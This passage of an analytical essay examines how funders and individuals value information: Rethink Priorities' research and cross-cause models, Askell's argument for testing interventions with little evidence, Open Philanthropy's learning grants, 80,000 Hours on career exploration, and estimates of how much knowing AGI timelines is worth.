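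Rethink Priorities cites a range of $50 to $100 per DALY for GiveWell's recommended charities, so by this estimate the research is about as good as the best of them. That depends heavily on the years of credit, meaning how much sooner the funder switches than it would have without the research. The example assumes one year. Two years would halve the cost to $25 per DALY, while six months would raise it to about $100. Halving the 30% chance that the funder follows the advice would also raise it to about $100. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that both numbers are very hard to estimate, and warns against taking literally even a funder's own account of what it would otherwise have done.

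The model also suggests that researchers need not work only with the most effective funders. In one animal welfare comparison, the research needed to move a funder from $20 to $10 per DALY costs $1.64 per DALY, while moving a similar funder from $6 to $5 costs $2.46. The less effective funder still pays twice as much per DALY afterwards, but its improvement is larger. This only works if that funder is willing to follow evidence, and some funders are bound to a particular theme by law or by their founders' wishes.

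Rethink Priorities lists other reasons for caution. Many of the inputs are guesses. Funders may have to wind down old programmes and find new partners before they can switch. Returns probably decline as researchers use up the most promising topics, and a funder that already supports good programmes is harder to improve. The model omits these effects, most of which would make research look less valuable.

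Rethink Priorities is also estimating the value of its own kind of work, and it depends on donors who might be persuaded by the result. It published the formulas and encouraged readers to enter their own numbers, which makes the bias easier to correct. A list of its past projects and what each funder did afterwards would be stronger evidence than any of the examples.

### Comparing causes

The model works best for research on the cost-effectiveness of particular programmes. Rethink Priorities says the model can assess research on more basic questions less easily, although much of the organisation's best-known work addresses such questions. Its Moral Weight Project, for example, asks how to compare the welfare of chickens, shrimps and other animals with that of humans. A funder that supports both bednets and campaigns for better treatment of hens could redirect a large share of its budget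 depending on the answer.

Funders have asked for such research. Open Philanthropy once described its comparisons between causes as "very intuitive and heuristic" and listed questions it wanted others to study. Rethink Priorities says it began the moral weight work on its own initiative and paid for most of it itself. It then planned a model for comparing causes, along with a series of reports on the cruxes. The funder model was part of that larger model. Rethink Priorities does not appear to have used it, or any other calculation, to estimate beforehand the value of the work on moral weights or the comparison of causes.

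The research now directs some donations. In *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities (2026) invited donors to give to a single pool, which it divides among funds for global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. It estimates how much good each fund does with an extra dollar and how quickly that falls as the fund grows. It then scores the funds under 14 worldviews, which differ on matters such as the importance of animals, the far future and risk, and combines the results in nine ways.

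Rethink Priorities promises to spend more on improving the model as the fund grows, because each improvement will then affect more money. This is a sound value-of-information argument. Rethink Priorities calculated the split for an assumed budget of $200 million, which it had not raised.

Changing a model's inputs shows which questions might be worth studying. One commenter doubted that 46% of the money should go to animal welfare when AI might soon transform the world. Rethink Priorities had already cut the estimated value of work outside AI by 40%, a figure based on informal conversations, and replied that even a 90% cut would not substantially change animal welfare's share. A careful study of that figure would therefore be worth little to this fund. The allocation can depend much more on whether a worldview gives any weight to effects more than 500 years away, but that is partly a question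 of values, which more data may not settle.

Another commenter asked whether the fund would pay for research on uncertainties like these, including comparisons between species. Rethink Priorities answered that the fund did not yet include research but might later.

There is less evidence about how much money the research has moved. In its review of 2025, Rethink Priorities reports supporting decision-makers with budgets in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but the size of a client's budget doesn't show how much of it the advice changed. The Cross-Cause Fund should eventually provide a better record, because Rethink Priorities has promised to show donors the fund's grants, but judging how much money moved will also require knowing where those donors would otherwise have given. One donor wrote under the announcement that they would strongly consider switching their donations to the fund,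 which is relevant but very limited evidence.

### Asking funders for their cruxes

The Unjournal pays experts to review social science research in public, and it tries to find out what funders need to know before it chooses what to review. According to its *Pivotal questions*, it asks organisations which open questions most affect their decisions and would be most valuable to answer. Its specialists rank the suggestions and work with the organisation to make each question precise enough to answer with a number. The Unjournal then records what the interested parties believe, commissions reviews of roughly two to five relevant papers, and publishes a synthesis.

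The Unjournal chose four questions for its pilot from 19 candidates. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, wanted to know how much plant-based foods replace animal products. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, suggested two questions about measuring wellbeing, and The Unjournal itself proposed one about the future cost of cultivated meat. Published estimates of that cost range from about $6 to $23 a pound, a wide enough range to matter to anyone deciding whether to fund the industry.

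The Unjournal ranks the questions through discussion and has not published a calculation of what each answer would be worth, though even a rough one would help. For example, The Unjournal suggests that better measurement of wellbeing could change whether StrongMinds, a charity that provides therapy for depression, ranks above or below bednets. In 2023, GiveWell estimated that $1,000 raises life satisfaction by 17 point-years if given to StrongMinds and by 70 if spent on bednets, where a point-year is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for a year. New evidence would have to change that ratio more than fourfold to reverse GiveWell's ranking. A funder whose estimates for the two are closer would have more reason to pay for the research.

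## Exploring new causes and careers at Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours

When GiveWell paid for the trial, it already thought it would probably fund reading glasses. A foundation choosing among causes, or a graduate choosing among careers, often knows far less about the options. In her 2017 talk *The Moral Value of Information*, the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that having little evidence about an option can be a reason to try it.

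### Askell's argument

Askell compares a coin nobody has tossed with one that has come up heads about half the time in a million tosses. A sensible person would put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50% for both. Five heads in a row would hardly change their estimate for the tested coin, but would raise it to 6/7, or about 86%, for the untested one if they had started out thinking every bias was equally likely. Askell calls an estimate "resilient" if new evidence is unlikely to change it much.

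She then imagines three $100 drugs for two diseases that doctors can't tell apart. Drug A adds ten years of life for patients with one disease and nothing for patients with the other, and drug B does the reverse, so each adds five years on average. Many trials support these figures. Drug C has had only one trial, which was very promising, and a cautious doctor expects it to add six years for patients with either disease. Drug C looks best, though many people would hesitate to prescribe it on so little evidence.

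Suppose the doctor thinks drug C is equally likely to add two years or ten, which averages to six. A $5,000 trial would show which is right. If drug C adds ten years, the doctor keeps prescribing it. If it adds two, the doctor returns to drug A or B and each patient gains three years. The trial is worth an average of 1.5 years for every future patient. Another trial of drug A or B would be worth almost nothing. Askell concludes that when two interventions look equally good, donors should generally prefer to test the one with less evidence behind it.

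She says the trial is worthwhile with more than 2,000 patients, but her figures imply a threshold of 200. The $5,000 would otherwise buy 50 courses of drug C, which would add 300 years of life. The trial adds 1.5 years per patient, so it would need 200 patients to match that.

The example works because it gives enough detail to answer all four questions, about the decision, the result, the gain and the cost. The trial would be a waste if the doctor expected only 100 more patients, or if the two possible values were 5.5 and 6.5 years, since both are better than drug A or B. The estimate for the untested coin has very little resilience, but testing the coin only helps someone who is going to bet on it.

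Askell's argument also favours testing an intervention, not just funding it. A doctor who prescribes drug C but never records how long the patients live learns nothing. Askell tentatively proposes that donors explicitly count the value of information when they compare causes, but she doesn't go as far as telling them to give heavily to promising ideas that have no evidence.

### How Open Philanthropy chose its causes

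Open Philanthropy was doing something like this before Askell's talk. It looked for causes that were important, neglected by other donors and tractable, meaning that a funder could make real progress. It began with "shallow" investigations, which consisted of a few conversations with experts and some background reading. Promising causes got a longer review of the research, many more conversations and sometimes a few "learning grants" to find out what there was to fund. Open Philanthropy chose its first set of causes in 2015 and 2016.

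In *Near-Term Grantmaking*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2013) described three ways of "giving to learn". A grant can give the funder better access to people who know a field, pay for work that produces useful information, or serve as an experiment. Karnofsky warned that it is easy to learn nothing from an experimental grant, because finding out what a project achieved usually takes a lot of work.

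Criminal justice reform in the United States is one example. Open Philanthropy's *BetaGov* describes a $200,000 grant from December 2013 to a project that helps public officials run their own randomised trials. It gives the exploration of criminal justice through learning grants as a reason for the grant, but does not estimate what the learning was worth. In July 2014, a Pew Charitable Trusts project that helps states reduce their prison populations received a much larger grant of $3 million over two years. Karnofsky (2014), in *Partnership with The Pew Charitable Trusts*, called it an opportunity for "both impact and learning". Open Philanthropy estimated that work with states averted one year of imprisonment for every $29 spent, but gave no figure for the value of the learning.

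When the grant ended, the foundation decided not to renew it. According to Coefficient Giving's *May 2017 Update on Grant to Pew Charitable Trusts* (2017), reform in each state had cost about 3.2 times as much as the foundation had assumed, the states' prison populations were about 2.2 times smaller, and the expected reductions were about 1.45 times larger. Together these differences made the state work about five times less cost-effective than assumed, at roughly $145 per year of imprisonment averted. About half the grant had gone to national work, which the foundation could not value with any confidence. Pew disputed parts of the analysis, partly because it left out work in other states.

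The foundation attributes its decision to stop mainly to a change of staff, although a lower estimate came first and may make the grant look like a successful experiment. It had hired a specialist, Chloe Cockburn, who thought other grants in the field would do more good. The foundation also thinks most of the lessons came before it paid out the money. It might have learned nearly as much from a smaller grant, although Pew might have been less forthcoming with a smaller donor.

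The foundation also wanted to learn how to fund policy work in general, which could improve grants in other causes. Open Philanthropy reports that as it made more grants, it changed its views on how to compare causes and came to see GiveWell's top charities as harder to beat. It later spun off its criminal justice programme with a $52 million grant to launch Just Impact, a fund run by the programme's former staff.

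Open Philanthropy has continued to give learning as a reason for grants. Some entries in its grants database include a standard note that it makes "experimental grants", with less vetting than usual, to learn about new approaches. Its *Learning, Experimentation, and Exploration* reports 38 grants worth more than $67 million, made in partnership with GiveWell. The total includes stopgap funding for programmes that were good value in themselves, so not all of it was spent to gain information. Neither the note nor the total comes with an estimate of what the foundation expected to learn.

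In *Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes*, Gertler and Smith (2022) invited outsiders to write essays of up to 5,000 words, mainly on which new cause the foundation should consider funding. They offered one prize of $25,000, three of $15,000, twenty of $500, and $200 each for up to 200 other entries, for a total of at most $120,000. In return, the foundation would get many ideas, all published for other donors to read, and a list of people it might hire. The announcement has no estimate of how likely an essay was to change a grant.

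The lack of published figures is weak evidence about how the foundation makes decisions. *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, September 2016) announced that the foundation had stopped writing in detail about every grant. Two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken Karnofsky more than 70 hours and still only outlined the reasoning. Staff still wrote internal documents recommending grants, and some of these may contain a value-of-information calculation. The change doesn't explain the lack of figures for the BetaGov and Pew grants, which date from the years when the foundation published its reasoning in detail.

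### Why fund a cause that looks worse?

Learning is one reason a large donor might support a cause that it rates below its best one. Diminishing returns are another, but they have to be steep. If cause X initially does ten times as much good per dollar as cause Y, the donor should turn to Y only when extra money for X has lost nine tenths of its effect. A donor who is unsure how to weigh people against animals, or the present against the far future, might also divide the money among causes favored by different moral views.

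Wanting to learn justifies less spending than either of these reasons, because a donor can usually learn from a small grant and stop. It is also a poor reason to fund Y if Y looks far worse than X. If Y looks a thousand times worse, X would stay ahead even if a study raised the estimate for Y a hundredfold. The donor might still learn something useful elsewhere, as Open Philanthropy hoped to do with Pew, but should then ask whether they could learn the same thing by funding a better cause.

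### Trying several careers

80,000 Hours' *Career exploration* applies value of information to careers by treating each job as partly an experiment. A job has the most information value if the path might be much better than the person's current best guess, the person is very unsure about it, and they can find out fairly quickly. A corporate job is often a poor experiment because many people who consider one are already fairly sure that it isn't their best long-term path, though it may still give them useful skills.

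The potential gains are large because 80,000 Hours thinks some careers do 10 or 100 times as much good as others. Someone who spends ten years searching and finds a path ten times as good will achieve as much in the next thirty years as they would have in 300 on the old path. If they do no good while searching and return to the old path if the search fails, the search breaks even when the chance of success is 1 in 27, or about 4%, for a path ten times as good, and 1 in 3 for a path only twice as good. They must also recognise the better path, and a year in a job teaches them more about whether they are good at the work than about how much it helps the world.

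80,000 Hours draws on research about when to stop searching. In the "secretary problem", an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the top candidate, the employer should reject the first 37% and then take the next one who is better than all of them. For a forty-year career, that would mean almost fifteen years of exploring. But this result assumes that searching has no downside and that only the best option has any value. 80,000 Hours thinks that dropping those assumptions shortens the search considerably, though being able to return to an earlier option lengthens it again. It settles on 5% to 20% of a career, or two to eight years, as a judgement informed by the mathematics rather than derived from it.

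80,000 Hours usually starts by recommending that readers rank career paths by how well they would turn out in, say, the best 10% of scenarios, try one near the top, and move to the next if it goes badly. Computer scientists use similar "upper confidence" methods, in which a program picks the option with the highest plausible value instead of the highest average. The strategy works only if failure does little harm and people can change course afterward. 80,000 Hours tells readers to have a backup plan, and warns that people who leave academia after a PhD may find it hard to return. In some fields, a careless newcomer can also do lasting damage.

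80,000 Hours advises people to be more willing to quit, and cites an experiment by the economist Steven Levitt in support. About 22,500 people who were torn about whether to make a big life change flipped a coin to decide. Those who made a change on an important question reported being 2.2 points happier on a ten-point scale, though 80,000 Hours thinks the effect might shrink in a repeat study. The result suggests that such people tend to stay put too long. But the experiment measured happiness, so it provides little evidence about whether those who made a change went on to do more good.

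Exploration is worth more when other people can use the results. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* suggests that the effective altruism community should put 5% to 30% of its resources into gaining information, through research or by trying new approaches. With 3,000 dedicated members, that would mean 150 to 900 people exploring full time, which 80,000 Hours guesses is more than were doing so at the time. It calls the range a very rough rule of thumb and gives no calculation for it. It also acknowledges that too few people may be suited to the work, and that information is worth less if the rest of the community doesn't act on it.

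### Two formal models

Algebra can help a donor decide which causes to investigate. Suppose the donor funds each cause in proportion to its estimated cost-effectiveness, so that a cause rated 10 gets $10 million and a cause rated 6 gets $6 million. The good done is the amount multiplied by the rating, so it grows with the square of the rating. If the current rating is v, and research would typically move it up or down by s (the standard deviation of the change), the expected good is v² without the research and v² + s² with it, so the research adds s².

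| | Cause X | Cause Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rating now | 10 | 6 |
| Rating after research (equal chances) | 9 or 11 | 1 or 11 |
| Good done without research | 100 | 36 |
| Expected good after research | 101 | 61 |
| Gain from research | 1 | 25 |

A donor who would fund both causes anyway should study Y, where research adds 25 times as much value as it does for X. A donor who funds only causes they have investigated should start with X, because its full value of 101 depends on the investigation. Ranking causes by v² + s² is therefore right only for the second donor.

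The algebra also assumes that every change in a rating changes the size of the grant, so any uncertainty makes research valuable. But a funder with a fixed bar only funds causes that meet it. If the bar were 12, neither cause would get a grant whatever the research found, so the research would be worth nothing.

*How Important is Exploration and Prioritization?*, a report written in 2022 and published in 2025, reaches the much more radical conclusion that people who want to do good should spend more than half their effort looking for new projects. It estimates that the effective altruism community was spending about 9% to 12% of its resources comparing causes.

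This conclusion depends on how unequal projects are in value. The author assumes that their value follows a power law, in which a few projects are vastly better than the rest. In a simplified model, the chance that a project is worth more than x is proportional to 1/x^α, where a smaller α means a more unequal distribution. The best of n projects is then typically worth about n^(1/α). If a share e of all effort goes to searching and the rest to the best project found, the good done is proportional to (1 − e) × e^(1/α), which is greatest when e = 1/(1 + α). Searching should therefore take a quarter of the effort if α is 3, half if α is 1, and more than half only if α is below 1. But an α of 1 or less implies that the average project has infinite value, which can't be true.

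The author makes a similar claim about choosing among known projects. With 100 equally promising and unrelated projects, evaluating each one should get as much effort as the direct work on the one chosen, which leaves about 1% of the total effort for direct work. If the projects' values are strongly correlated, that share might rise to about 10%. Both figures assume that evaluation can identify the best project, an assumption the author calls quite unrealistic.

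The author acknowledges these weaknesses, giving a 45% chance that the claim about searching is true and only a 20% chance that it is true for roughly the reasons in the model. The model also leaves out projects that do harm and mostly ignores diminishing returns. It gives donors a reason to ask how unequal their options are, but it doesn't justify spending half a budget on searching.

### The value of knowing when advanced AI will arrive

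*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimated the value of information about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will arrive. No trial can settle this question, but the answer affects how fast a funder that wants to reduce the risks of AGI should spend. The funder should spend quickly if AGI is coming soon, but can invest the money and spend more later if it is further off.

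Cook calculated the best spending schedule under two forecasts, a short one with an even chance of AGI by 2027 and a medium one with an even chance by 2039. Cook judged the schedules by the probability that AGI goes well, with later years discounted. A funder almost certain of the medium forecast would do 40% better by that measure if it became convinced of the short one and changed its schedule. The opposite correction would improve the result by 20%. Cook's fuller analysis contradicts this summary, finding larger gains for people who are wrongly confident in the short forecast. The medium forecast came from Metaculus, a forecasting website, but Cook guessed the parameters of the spending model.

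The 40% gain applies only to a funder who is confident, wrong and then persuaded, so the expected value of studying the question is lower. If a study had a 5% chance of bringing that about, the expected gain would be 2%. Cook also found that a funder would gain almost nothing by changing its schedule after a small change of mind, such as moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the short forecast.

In 2022 Cook believed that funders were spending too slowly even for the medium forecast. If so, they didn't need a better forecast to know that they should spend more. The estimate is also old now, and a funder would need new forecasts to redo it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, adds that the funder should consider how much its money could achieve in each scenario as well as how likely each one is.

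### When "info value" becomes an excuse

Anyone can defend a doubtful project by pointing to what it might teach. In *Getting Actual Value from "Info Value"*, Nikola, tlevin and colleagues (2023) complain that organisers of effective altruism groups often run programmes "for the info value" and then put little effort into them. If such a programme fails, nobody can tell whether the idea was bad or the organisers were careless. Organisers are also less likely to write about failures than successes, so other groups repeat the same mistakes.

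An example with invented numbers shows how much information a careless test can lose. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad idea succeeds 10% of the time however well people run it, while a good one succeeds 80% of the time if they run it well and 30% if they run it badly. If a well-run test fails, the chance that the idea is good falls from 50% to 18%. If a badly run test fails, the chance falls only to 44%, which would rarely change anyone's plans. Success in a badly run test is still informative, because it raises the chance to 75%.

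Nikola and colleagues describe a failed experiment of their own, which they think they ran reasonably well. Organisers at Harvard had been holding reading groups on *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. Each student joined a fixed group with a set time and a discussion leader. About 60% of those who signed up came to the first meeting and about 15% finished. In 2022 the organisers tried large open meetings with pizza on Mondays and Tuesdays, and let people come to either. About 50 people signed up, about 20% of them came in the first week and about 10% finished. The organisers concluded that people don't turn up unless someone will notice their absence.

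There was no control group, so the comparison supports only part of that conclusion. At the old rates, about 30 of the 50 would have come to the first meeting, but only about 10 did. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The difference in finishers, about five against seven or eight, could easily be luck. Even the drop in first-week attendance may have another cause, because many people were not free on either day. Assigning sign-ups at random to the two formats would have separated the effect of the format from differences between terms, but it would not have shown whether the problem was accountability or the timetable. The result still gives groups considering the open format a reason to avoid it, whatever the cause.

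The reading group example also supports rough reasoning. A reading group takes a few evenings and some pizza, and formally estimating its information value might take longer than running it. Karnofsky made this point about grants in 2013, writing that a $50,000 grant was too small to justify the scrutiny GiveWell gave its top charities, but that a grant in the millions would call for a serious investigation.

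The Cause Exploration Prizes fit this defence well. If an essay led Open Philanthropy to move $10 million to a cause 10% better than the alternative, the gain would be worth $1 million, so a 12% chance of that would cover the $120,000 in prizes. The staff time needed to read the entries would raise the threshold, because 224 entries at the maximum length would total more than a million words. But a foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars could reasonably go ahead on an estimate this crude.

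The defence for not doing a calculation beforehand is weaker for the $3 million Pew grant, or for someone planning to spend eight years exploring careers. It also doesn't justify skipping the follow-up. A busy funder is least likely to follow up on small experimental grants, but without follow-up it doesn't get the information it paid for. Open Philanthropy planned to follow up with BetaGov and said it would consider more funding if the project succeeded, but its grant page doesn't say what would count as success, which would have taken one more sentence.
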